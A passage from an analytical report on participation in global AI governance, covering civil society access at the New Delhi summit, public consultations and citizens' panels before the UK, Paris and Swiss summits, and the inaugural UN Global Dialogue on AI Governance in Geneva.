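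India was the first country in the Global South to host one of the summits. It organised the preparation around seven themes, which it called "chakras", with a working group for each. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that India also set up expert groups and accredited events run by outside organisations, some of which were part of the main programme. Hickok and colleagues work for two organisations that ran a side event for more than 400 people, so they saw the arrangements first-hand.

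Anyone could register for the India AI Impact Summit. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026) reports that registrations passed 300,000 and that the government added a sixth day and longer exhibition hours to cope with the crowds. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives a total of 600,000 recorded participants. This total is a poor measure of how many people discussed policy, because the summit included a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. It may also count people once for each day they attended.

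On the fourth day, 19 February, the organisers closed the venue to the public. Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave his speech, heads of government and ministers held their plenary, and company executives met government leaders in the evening. The declaration also gives 19 February as the date of the gathering of governments. Hickok and colleagues write that civil society was not permitted to attend. The summit drew several hundred thousand people, but India still kept a closed meeting much like the second day at Bletchley Park, with executives in the room and most other guests outside.

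Alondra Nelson, who had signed the critical communiqué at Bletchley Park, welcomed New Delhi as the first summit that did not require an invitation. But she pointed out, according to Alanoca and Okolo, that civil society had been kept out while the technology executives were there. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

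Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) is harsher, saying that strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". One of its examples is an automated welfare system in the state of Telangana that, by its account, has excluded thousands of people from help with food, income and housing. Amnesty argued that world leaders praised India's technology while such cases were "papered over". A host that controls the programme can leave out such embarrassing subjects even if the people affected can attend the exhibition.

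The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), a report on a workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions, is more favourable. It credits New Delhi with involving organisations from the Global Majority as earlier summits had not. The initiative had helped organise one of the side events, so it had some interest in giving this credit. Yet Hickok and colleagues, who include two of the initiative's staff, are critical about civil society's influence. They conclude that India gave civil society more space but set the terms itself, and that the discussions had little connection with the decisions. This seems the fairest reading, and it is compatible with Amnesty's point, which is specifically about rights.

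The organisers responded mainly to complaints about crowding. ThePrint's *Vaishnaw apologises, but chaos spills over to Day 2 of AI Summit* (2026) reports long queues, repeated security checks and sessions that ended abruptly. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, apologised on the second day and said the organisers were "open-minded" and working on the problems. The extra day also helped, at least for people who lived nearby. None of this addressed the closure on 19 February. Security was an obvious reason for the closure, with more than 20 heads of state and government expected, but it does not explain why executives could enter and civil society could not.

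#### The declaration and its endorsers

The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports the 88 endorsers announced on 21 February. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 endorsers, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly three quarters of them have endorsed the text.

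This group is much wider than in 2023, with 74 countries from outside the G20, compared with 13 at Bletchley Park. It covers nearly half of the UN's members. The number of African countries rose from three to twelve, and the number of Latin American and Caribbean countries from two to thirteen. Four Central Asian states and Fiji also endorsed, though their regions had no endorsers in 2023. The list still includes few of the poorest countries. Of the 26 that the World Bank classed as low-income in 2023, only Ethiopia, the Gambia, Mozambique and Rwanda endorsed.

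The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed this time, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye were the only G20 countries that did not. Participation was wider, but Nigeria, which had endorsed the texts of all three earlier summits, did not endorse this one.

Many rival governments could agree partly because the declaration commits them to very little. They "take note of" six initiatives, which means acknowledging them without promising support. One is a "voluntary and non-binding" charter for spreading access to AI resources, and another is a network of scientific institutions. On security, the governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Paris statement had called for AI based on human rights, warned against market concentration and reaffirmed a planned UN dialogue on AI governance. The New Delhi text does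 none of these, which may have made it easier for the American government to endorse.

### Did wider participation weaken the results?

At first sight, the record supports keeping meetings small. The promises at Bletchley Park and in Seoul were about particular companies and their most capable models, while the largest summit produced a declaration of mostly voluntary initiatives. Deccan Herald's opinion article *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* describes Bletchley Park as exclusive but the closest the series has come to concrete government commitments with tangible requirements for technology companies.

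The summit audience of 600,000 cannot have softened the New Delhi declaration, because governments had circulated a revised draft beforehand, as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows. The same is true of Paris. Most of the added participants at these summits did not help write the declarations, which is what civil society complained about, so critics cannot fairly blame them for the result.

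The number of governments is a more plausible cause of the soft language. A text that both the United States and China, or both Israel and Iran, must accept will leave out many subjects. But governments also wrote soft language when there were far fewer than 90 endorsers. The Bletchley Declaration, with 28 countries, created no legal duties, and neither did the Seoul leaders' declaration, with ten.

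The most specific promises in the first three summits came from groups much smaller than the summit as a whole. Examples include the testing agreement and the companies' commitments in Seoul. In Paris, nine governments from four continents, including Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, founded a platform for public-interest AI, later named Current AI, and France announced $400 million for it. That summit had more than 1,000 guests in the Grand Palais, so a small group can evidently still reach an agreement at a large summit if somebody prepares it. Access Now considered another Paris initiative, a coalition on the environmental effects of AI, weak from the outset because its members had made no financial commitment.

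Limiting a summit to a small group also does not guarantee that participants keep their promises. Most of the leading developers were reportedly slow to carry out the testing agreement, which came from the most exclusive meeting in the series.

There is better evidence that a wide *agenda* takes attention away from safety commitments. Companies were due to present their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, so it was the natural place to examine them in detail. The French Presidency planned to take stock of the voluntary commitments, but the summit had five themes, and in the final statement the governments only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", in a short paragraph on trust and safety. France could have admitted just as many people and still given those frameworks a full day. Velasco and colleagues had warned before the summit that adding broad subjects could shift its focus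 from the few developers of advanced AI to a much larger group of technology companies.

### What else changed

The Biden administration took part in the first two summits. Donald Trump, who strongly disliked AI regulation, returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. A closed meeting that February would have involved the same American government, and Vance very probably would not have welcomed new safety duties for American companies even in front of a smaller audience.

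Hosts also stopped presenting safety as the main subject. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) notes that both the British and American safety institutes changed their names within two years of the Bletchley Park summit. He also notes that many attendees described the Paris summit as more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Euronews (2025) reported corporate side events and a DJ who closed the first day. Alanoca and Okolo see the New Delhi summit as continuing the move in Paris away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

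The later hosts had a commercial reason to please companies. The French Presidency's press kit describes at length how France's cheap low-carbon electricity suits data centres, and Macron announced nearly €110 billion of private investment. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) puts the New Delhi figure at $200 billion. A government that hopes to attract investors will want a big event with many executives, and will hesitate to embarrass them with strict demands. The same motive could explain both the longer guest list and the weaker promises, so neither need have caused the other.

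People also disagree about what counts as a weak result. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on safety even though they thought the summit had missed its chance on governance. A minister from a country without data centres may find a charter on access to computing power more useful than a test of OpenAI's next model. Summits with other priorities are bound to do badly if they are judged by the specific duties they set for frontier developers.

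Four summits are too few to separate these influences. The countries, the American administration and the main subject stayed nearly the same between Bletchley Park and Seoul, so comparing those two summits cannot show the effect of adding countries. All three changed in the nine months between Seoul and Paris. Between Paris and New Delhi, the American administration stayed the same and the summit became much larger, while the United States and the United Kingdom went from refusing to endorse to endorsing. These comparisons do not establish whether larger summits produce wider or narrower agreement.

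The Paris working groups allow a fairer comparison, because they had the same host and the same few months. The group on public-interest AI had over 200 people and preceded the summit's best-funded result, a platform for public-interest AI. The much smaller group on work led to a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. But France had wanted the platform from the start, and foundations and companies were ready to help pay for it, so even here the size of the group may have made little difference.

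## Public consultations and citizens' panels

Even the Paris working groups were mostly for people who follow AI policy for work. Everyone else's views can reach a summit only if somebody collects them and passes them to the host. A consultation gathers opinions from whoever chooses to answer. In a citizens' panel, a small group of ordinary people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

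In public consultations and citizens' panels, the organisers choose the questions, someone condenses the answers into a few pages, and the summit's host decides whether to use them. Taking part does not give people a seat at the summit.

| Exercise | Who took part | How they were recruited | When results were ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pre-summit engagement, 2023 | Hundreds of people at 24 events, plus online questions | Mostly through partner organisations | By the day before the summit |
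| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | About a dozen members of the public | By lottery | In the week of the summit |
| Paris consultation, 2024 | 11,661 people online and over 200 experts | Open website; separate expert consultation | Two months before the summit |
| Swiss exercise, 2026 | 42 people at a roundtable; 55 written submissions | By invitation; open online form | 14 months before the summit |

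### The UK's engagement before Bletchley Park

The UK government presented its engagement programme as a way to make up for the summit's short guest list. It planned four official events in October 2023, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, and promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning". Interest was high, so officials and partners added more events, including roundtables with investors and think tanks. Ministers attended most of the 24 events.

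Some of these events were nearly as hard to get into as the summit. The British Academy held a private roundtable. techUK advertised its own roundtable as an opportunity for members, warned that places were limited, and stopped taking expressions of interest because too many people wanted to come.

Anyone in the world with an account could put questions to Matt Clifford on X on 2 October or to Michelle Donelan on LinkedIn on 16 October. However, question-and-answer sessions mainly let officials explain their plans.

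Two of the engagement events also came too late to affect the summit's list of sessions. The government released the programme on 16 October, before the events with techUK on 17 October and the Royal Society on 25 October. These events could still influence what ministers said in the sessions.

Officials then condensed everything into one summary under four headings: opportunities, risks to society, international leadership and regulation. In it, the UK government warned that a statement might reflect the views of many participants or "valuable insight from at least one participant", and that the events had not tested whether people agreed. This makes the summary hard to use. For example, readers can't tell whether one participant or half of them raised the concern that even safely deployed AI could affect jobs.

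The summary matches the summit's results most clearly on scientific evidence. Participants wanted a single assessment of what researchers around the world knew about AI risks, and officials added that the UK would be well placed to lead one. Governments then backed Bengio's scientific report at the summit. The engagement may have strengthened the case for the report, but the government wrote the summary shortly before the summit and could have highlighted a request it already intended to meet. In the chair's summary, the UK government credited the earlier conversations with helping to make the discussions "substantive" and "practical", but did not name anything they had changed.

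There is better evidence that outsiders changed the agenda before the formal engagement began. According to Michael Birtwhistle, the agenda had already widened over the summer, and Donelan opened the formal engagement only in early September. Organisations that already had officials' attention could press their case in July, but people who first heard of the summit through a LinkedIn post in October had missed that chance.

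### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the critical open letter that October, also organised a People's Panel on AI alongside the summit. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people by lottery, recruited about a dozen members of the public. In this kind of recruitment, organisers usually invite many randomly chosen households, then draw the final group from those who reply so that it roughly matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and education.

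The members spent several days at the AI Fringe, where they listened to talks, questioned specialists and, with the help of facilitators, discussed what they had heard. They needed no prior knowledge of AI. Unlike an opinion poll, which records people's current views, a panel is meant to find out what they would think after a few days of learning and debate.

The panel's recommendations included a global body to govern AI that would include citizens alongside governments, companies and scientists. Members also wanted a continuing national conversation about AI, better public education, and support for people whose work it changes. The organiser, Connected by Data, campaigns for similar public involvement, so its choice of events and questions may have influenced the call for more of it. The recommendation about work is better evidence of the members' own concerns, because they were chosen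 by lottery and raised the subject even though ministers had said that the summit was not focused on the labour market.

The government does not seem to have published a formal response. The panel was not officially commissioned, and ministers had never promised to answer it. It finished after the governments at Bletchley Park had agreed their declaration, so its recommendations could affect only later policy.

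According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel bulletin* (2024), the panel's organisers had not planned any work after the summit, but they were struck by the members' wish to keep speaking up and supported follow-up discussions until the end of March 2024. That month, panel members and staff of the government's technology department were listed as contributors to *Nothing About Us Without Us* (2024), a presentation at a conference in London. Officials were therefore in contact with the panel, but contributing to the same presentation did not oblige the department to accept or reject any of the panel's proposals.

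### The consultation before Paris

France worked on a much larger exercise with five outside organisations: the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, a technology policy centre at Sciences Po, the French Digital Council, a non-profit called The Future Society, and Make.org, which runs online consultations. The insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the organisation Fathom supported the public part of the exercise.

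From 16 September to 4 November 2024, anyone could go online to submit a short proposal for shaping AI to serve the public good, or vote for, against or neutral on other people's proposals. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (Make.org, 2024) reports 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. Unless some proposals were written jointly, at most one participant in twenty wrote one. The average participant voted about ten times. Make.org accepted 502 of the proposals, which received about 240 votes each on average. The results page gives a total of 649 proposals rather than 575, without explaining the difference.

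Make.org classed proposals as popular if more than 63% of votes were in favour. It classed them as controversial if less than 55% were in favour and more than 20% were against, even when supporters outnumbered opponents. Analysts then grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and nine controversial ideas.

Popular ideas included keeping AI under human control, limiting it to certain uses, labelling AI-generated content, and harmonising ethics and governance worldwide. Some people wanted regular scientific reports modelled on those about climate change. Stopping the use of AI altogether was controversial. So was using AI to simplify administrative procedures, although 56 proposals suggested it, more than for any other popular or controversial idea. If Make.org had counted proposals instead of votes, it could have reported this use of AI as the public's first priority.

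The Future Society separately consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. As The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* explains, they went into more detail about how to carry out proposals and coordinate the groups involved. The organisers combined the two strands into five priorities:

- global governance with a role for civil society and the Global South;
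- shared safety standards, with a public report card on companies' commitments;
- education about AI for everyone, and a task force on disruption to jobs;
- standards for AI's environmental impact;
- AI for public-interest problems.

Combining them made it unclear who had asked for what. The public had been divided over using AI to solve problems such as food shortages and armed conflict, yet AI for public-interest problems became a joint priority, and the five headings do not show the disagreement. The organisers did recommend concentrating on areas with broad support, including health care and climate action.

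The organisers presented the results at the OECD's headquarters in Paris on 9 December, two months before the summit and more than a month before EU governments discussed the first draft of the statement. According to Make.org's *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, President Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, thanked the thousands of participants and said she was glad they were "calling us to action because it is the aim of the Summit". Her reply did not address any of the proposals.

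Several of the summit's results, such as the platform for public-interest AI and the observatories on jobs, resemble the priorities. However, both subjects were already summit themes, and the working groups had started in the summer, before the website opened. The proposed report card is a better test of influence because it would have put some pressure on companies. In the Paris statement, governments only noted the companies' existing voluntary commitments.

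### The Swiss exercise of April 2026

Switzerland's summit preparations included an early consultation, an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026. Two outside organisations ran it with the government's help: GenAI Zürich, which holds an annual AI conference, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and conflict. The founder of ICT4Peace moderated the roundtable with two Swiss ambassadors, one of whom, Markus Reubi, leads the summit project at the foreign ministry.

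The organisers also put a form online. In GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shape Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy*, they told respondents that their answers would inform the government's Plateforme Tripartite, a forum for discussing digital policy with outside groups, which was to meet on Monday 13 April. The deadline was Friday 10 April, so the organisers had one weekend to deal with the last of the 55 submissions. Three of the submissions had no substantive answers.

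The questions covered Switzerland's strengths, gaps in international policy, possible partners, practical tools and ways to include more people. Although they concerned a world summit, their standpoint was national. One question was which outcomes Switzerland was "better suited to achieve than others", and another was what Swiss researchers and companies could contribute.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) presents the results as a synthesis of recurring themes, not a representative survey. It leaves comments unattributed because both parts of the exercise took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

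The paper concludes that inclusion has to be "designed as a process" rather than added to the event itself. This means involving people while the host is still choosing subjects, through working groups, regional meetings and online contributions in several languages. Participants also wanted the host to explain how it set the agenda, chose guests and used the input. Some respondents proposed faster visas and payment for people from poorer countries. The paper recommends making the participation of the Global South "a co-design principle, not a representation target".

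The exercise itself fell well short of this. The paper gives attendance at the roundtable as 42 but lists 43 names. Most of the people listed worked for Swiss universities, companies and associations, or for the Swiss offices of firms such as Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia. The only government bodies were Swiss, and there was no trade union or UN agency. One firm, solar Masr, appears to be Egyptian. The list of people who filled in the form is similar, with one student at what appears to be a Pakistani university. Affiliations don't show where people grew up, and several participants may know the Global South well. But no government, university or civic group from those countries seems to have helped design anything.

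The authors also stress how often the roundtable and the written submissions agreed. At least nine of the 54 named respondents were in both groups, so some of that agreement is the same people making the same point twice. The participants' interests also show in the recommendations, which include more investment in AI infrastructure and Swiss computing power for regulated industries, and cite ICT4Peace's own toolkit as an example of what the summit could offer.

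It is too early to judge the consultation's effect on the summit. Switzerland later chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the summit's theme, and "trust" was one of the most common words in the consultation. This is weak evidence of influence, because the word is also among the most common in Swiss diplomacy and government officials wrote the consultation questions. Stronger evidence would be a subject on the Geneva agenda that the officials had not already suggested.

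### Volunteers and lotteries

An open call attracts people who hear about it, have time and care about the subject, so the responses can be heavily biased. From December 2025 to January 2026, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French government advisory council, asked the public about digital technology, and 6,122 people answered. Its report, *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, says that managers and senior professionals made up 45% of respondents and manual workers 0.4%, or about 25 people, although each group is roughly a fifth of the French workforce. The council also noted that 31.5% of the population has difficulty using digital services, so another online form would not correct the bias.

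Recruiting more volunteers does not correct this bias. If manual workers stay away at the same rate, managers are just as overrepresented in a consultation ten times as large. Make.org compared the age and sex of its participants with French population figures, which is useful, but a group can match the population on both and still consist mainly of people who follow technology news.

Open calls are still useful for finding arguments. A nurse or a translator may know of a problem that no official has considered, and one well-explained submission is enough to raise it. But an open call cannot show how common a view is in the population, so responses from 11,661 volunteers do not justify a sentence such as "citizens want X".

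Choosing participants by lottery reduces that bias but does not remove it, because people can still decline the invitation. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes citizens' assemblies as groups of everyday people, chosen by lottery, who deliberate until they find common ground that a large majority can accept. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on a 40-member assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 residents. The final report came out in February 2026, two months before the Zürich roundtable, but GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace did not draw on it.

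The survey is better suited than the assembly to estimating how many people hold an opinion. If researchers choose 734 people purely at random, the share of them who hold an opinion will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true figure. With 40 people the margin is about 15 points, and with a dozen it is nearly 30. A small panel is more useful for learning people's reasons and whether a mixed group can agree after hearing the evidence. The result also depends on who chose that evidence, so the organisers should publish the list of speakers.

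Even an excellent national panel reflects the views of only one country, and the UK has less than 1% of the world's population. A British panel can say a good deal about how AI should affect British schools and workplaces, but its members have probably never labelled data for a foreign company or depended on a chatbot that barely works in their language. They may sympathise with people who have, but they can't report what those people would choose.

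### A citizens' assembly for the world

Several groups have proposed solving this by recruiting participants from many countries. In mid-2024, Connected by Data used interviews and workshops to develop five models for citizens' assemblies on AI. According to a summary in The Living Library, one is a "deliberative review of AI summits and scientific reports", in which citizens would examine what governments and experts had produced.

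Democracy Without Borders reports that a coalition launched at the Paris summit planned to involve 10,000 people from more than 100 countries in 2025 and 2026, representative of each country's population in age, sex and education. The coalition wanted to combine local discussions with a global deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they discuss a subject to see whether their views change. France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom joined or supported the coalition, so the governments behind three of the summits have endorsed the idea in principle. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes a much smaller first trial, an assembly of 70 students coordinated by the École normale supérieure and Yale University.

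A global assembly would add people whom no summit has heard from in any organised way. If it distributed 100 places by population, India and China would together have about 35 and the UK would have one. Farmers from Bihar and shopkeepers from Lagos would discuss AI with office workers from Lyon, and they might rank its risks quite differently from specialists meeting in Bletchley or Zürich. The assembly could also show whether people from rival countries agree where their governments don't.

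A precedent from climate policy is the 2021 Global Assembly, in which 100 people from 49 countries met online for 68 hours before and during the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Every session needed interpreters and facilitators, and some members needed help getting an internet connection.

An assembly of 10,000 people would cost much more. If each gave two days and received $50 a day, payments to participants alone would total $1 million, before recruitment, translation, travel and staff in a hundred countries. Each country would have about 100 participants on average, enough for a rough national picture but too few to reliably compare, say, rural and urban Kenyans. Some governments may not allow outsiders to recruit citizens at random and ask them to speak freely. An assembly also takes months to prepare, while a host often settles the agenda within a few months of choosing the theme.

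### When consultation replaces influence

The main objection to public consultations and citizens' panels is that a host can listen to thousands of people and gain good publicity without changing any decisions. City AM's *Why the next part of the Government's AI safety plan should be citizen engagement* gives an example from 2023. When its author asked how the government was encouraging public participation, the minister for AI pointed to the pre-summit events and to two earlier policy consultations, each with a little over 400 responses. This answer addressed how many people had been consulted, but not what influence they had.

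Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* also argues that decision-makers treated many early public-input projects on AI as "nice to have" and kept them apart from the main work of governance. The four exercises before the summits fit this description fairly well. Some may have affected a minister's thinking, but none left a public record of a decision that changed because of what participants said.

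A consultation may give officials arguments they use later, and the members of the People's Panel clearly valued the experience. Consultation does the most harm when a host uses it to justify leaving out an organisation, such as a trade union, that could have negotiated, pressed for an answer and complained publicly if it got none. The 11,661 people who voted on a website have no way to act together afterwards.

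*A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for connecting the public to decisions. Davies and his co-authors ask leaders to create "docking points", stages in the official process where leaders must hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations around the world. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for the staff who link them to international meetings. The proposal suggests starting with the Geneva summit and the UN's new dialogue on AI. Davies and his co-authors come from the University of Sheffield, Connected by Data, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation, according to the university's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). Some of these organisations promote or run public deliberations, so they have an interest in seeing the proposal adopted. But they are right that the public's recommendations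 need an official route to decision-makers.

A simpler safeguard is for the host to promise in advance that it will publish a response to every recommendation, with reasons for each refusal. Elected governments would still be free to decide, but the host could not ignore a recommendation without breaking its promise. Responding would also take little work. Nobody could reply individually to 121,325 votes, but the Paris exercise ended with 15 popular ideas, the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland with 20 proposals and the Zürich exercise with 15 recommendations. An official could answer any of these lists in a few pages.

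A host's response to a consultation is more useful if it comes early. If the host asks for ideas before announcing the theme and replies before fixing the programme, people have time to object to the reply. Switzerland at least started 14 months ahead, which left more time for this than in any of the earlier exercises.

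## Forums open to every government

Consultations and citizens' panels let people advise a summit they cannot attend. In a standing forum, every state may take part by right, and companies, researchers and civil society have a recognised way to participate that does not depend on one host's preferences. The United Nations now has such a forum for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

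### The Dialogue's mandate

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, agreed to start the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology. The members settled the details by consensus on 26 August 2025, in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue is to meet every year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" are to discuss seven subjects, including safety, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries. The mandate excludes military AI.

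For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, who choose the main topics and write a summary. In 2026 they were the UN ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Neither country had its own delegation at Bletchley Park. The co-chairs for 2027 come from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people.

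The host country therefore has far less power than the host of an AI summit. Switzerland was the host, but it could not exclude Chad or keep jobs off the agenda.

The General Assembly gave the Dialogue little authority or money. Its mandate covers only discussion, although India's minister told the meeting that it was "a deciding forum". UN bodies have to staff the Dialogue from their existing budgets, and the resolution only encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries. Member states can end the arrangement when they review the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027.

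### Who could attend

Governments registered by sending a diplomatic note naming their delegates. A charity, university or company needed a letter on official letterhead from its head or the relevant department, and the United Nations did not admit individuals without an organisation. The organisers reviewed every request. An international union federation, which had no way to apply for the Bletchley summit, could easily meet these requirements, but a loose network of people who label data for AI companies might not have a letterhead.

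Registration closed on 25 June, eleven days before the opening, although Switzerland normally takes up to 15 days to decide on a visa. Richardson's notes on the second day, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (2026), record complaints from African representatives that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings. One suggestion was an "AI passport" for these experts.

Attendance figures vary widely. On the first day, Tammsaar told reporters that there were more than 4,000 participants, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the number at over 4,200, from more than 170 countries, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The United Nations now counts over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 non-state and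 international organisations. The lowest figure, 2,200 participants, comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), in an account of a talk with the co-chairs. The higher numbers may include people who registered but did not come.

Even the UN's figure of 163 countries is nearly six times the number at Bletchley Park and well above the 118 or so in New Delhi. It also means that about thirty member states were missing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 sat at the same table, but it is more accurate to say that all 193 had a right to take part.

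### Who could speak

At the Dialogue's formal launch in New York in September 2025, the organisers mixed non-governmental speakers in with the governments. Each delegation had three minutes before the microphone cut off automatically, according to the United Nations' *High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). In Geneva, the two-day plenary programme instead gave governments three and a half hours to themselves, with a separate two and a half hours for moderated discussion among governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

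If every government had kept to three minutes, 163 statements would have taken more than eight hours. The co-chairs invited delegations to email their national statements for publication on the website. Governments and other groups could also speak in four thematic discussions if they had signed up beforehand. At least two of these ran at the same time, so a minister with one adviser faced the same problem as at Bletchley Park.

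Ministers from Chad, Iraq, the Maldives, Pakistan and Zimbabwe spoke on the second afternoon. None of these countries had been at Bletchley Park. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Pakistan's minister said that inclusion meant "a voice in writing the rules" and that without investment it was "an empty promise". The minister from the Maldives asked the countries with the most advanced technology to build it "as a bridge, not as a wall".

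But these were mostly prepared speeches rather than exchanges. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups said that chances to talk directly with governments had been limited. They also found women and Indigenous Peoples underrepresented, and asked the organisers to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead.

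### What text results, and who writes it

The Geneva meeting did not end with a declaration. The two co-chairs wrote a summary, which no government had to endorse, and drew on the sessions and on more than 1,500 written submissions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
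- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few people at the meeting would have disagreed with these points. The five coalitions had asked the co-chairs for stronger ones, including bans or moratoria on mass biometric surveillance and on AI systems that target people without meaningful human control, but neither proposal is among the four areas. The co-chairs were looking for convergence, and they could not honestly have reported it on a ban that many governments had never discussed.

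The text from the second Dialogue will matter more than the earlier summary. The Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the AI summit in Geneva. Its co-chairs are to hold intergovernmental consultations and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. They must take the summary and other groups' contributions into account, but only governments will negotiate the wording.

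### What non-state groups gained since Bletchley Park

The four levels of participation, from attending to drafting, show where the UN's rules improve on those of 2023.

| Level | Bletchley Park, 2023 | UN Dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Only if the UK invited them | Any organisation could apply, subject to review |
| Speaking | In private roundtables; summaries without names | In public sessions, mostly by signing up beforehand |
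| Setting the agenda | Informal pressure, then a short engagement programme | Six months of consultations, and a chance to co-chair a thematic discussion |
| Drafting or endorsing | None for civil society; nine developers took part in the testing agreement | None |

The clearest gain is at the third level. In consultations that began in January 2026, non-state groups could comment on the meeting's structure as well as its subjects. At a session in March, the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) answered the co-chairs' questions about the Dialogue's purpose. Non-state groups could later apply to co-chair a thematic discussion with a government if they put forward a senior representative. Four people from outside government also chaired roundtables at Bletchley Park, but at the UK's invitation.

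*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions and that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. It also points out that nobody knows how far the suggestions will affect the Dialogue, because evidence from civil society has no formal weight in it. The public consultations before the summits have the same weakness, although groups at the UN can at least attend the meeting and object there.

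Unions and charities that would have been left out of Bletchley Park are clearly better off under the UN's rules, but the small meeting may have offered more influence to the few organisations invited to its second day. In 2023 Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute could address government leaders and the heads of AI companies in one restricted session, while an organisation in Geneva was one of more than a thousand.

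### Disagreements over the Dialogue

The United States opposes the idea behind the Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi in February 2026, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He objected to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The American government did attend the Dialogue in Geneva. Aneja and Gupta describe it as outside or on the edge of the Dialogue, but only "on the edge" is accurate. It sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, while many other countries sent ministers. She argued that industry understands where AI is heading and government is less well informed, so voluntary cooperation between the two was the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to keep up. She also presented the spread of American AI as an occasion for bilateral diplomacy.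 An open forum can thus let the leading AI power state its position without bringing it any closer to accepting common rules.

China has been much warmer towards the UN. Its ambassador spoke in the discussion on AI divides, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a framework centred on the UN. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Less than two weeks after the Dialogue, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues, reporting on an expert discussion, note that none of the signatories were Western and few were African.

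There is also a dispute over who should count as a participant, since a government can support the UN's role in AI and still want governments to make all the decisions. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that promotes human rights online, released a statement with its outside advisers to coincide with the meeting. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that they called for "genuine, inclusive multistakeholder processes" that put the people most affected at the centre. They also wanted the Dialogue to connect existing forums and avoid duplicating them.

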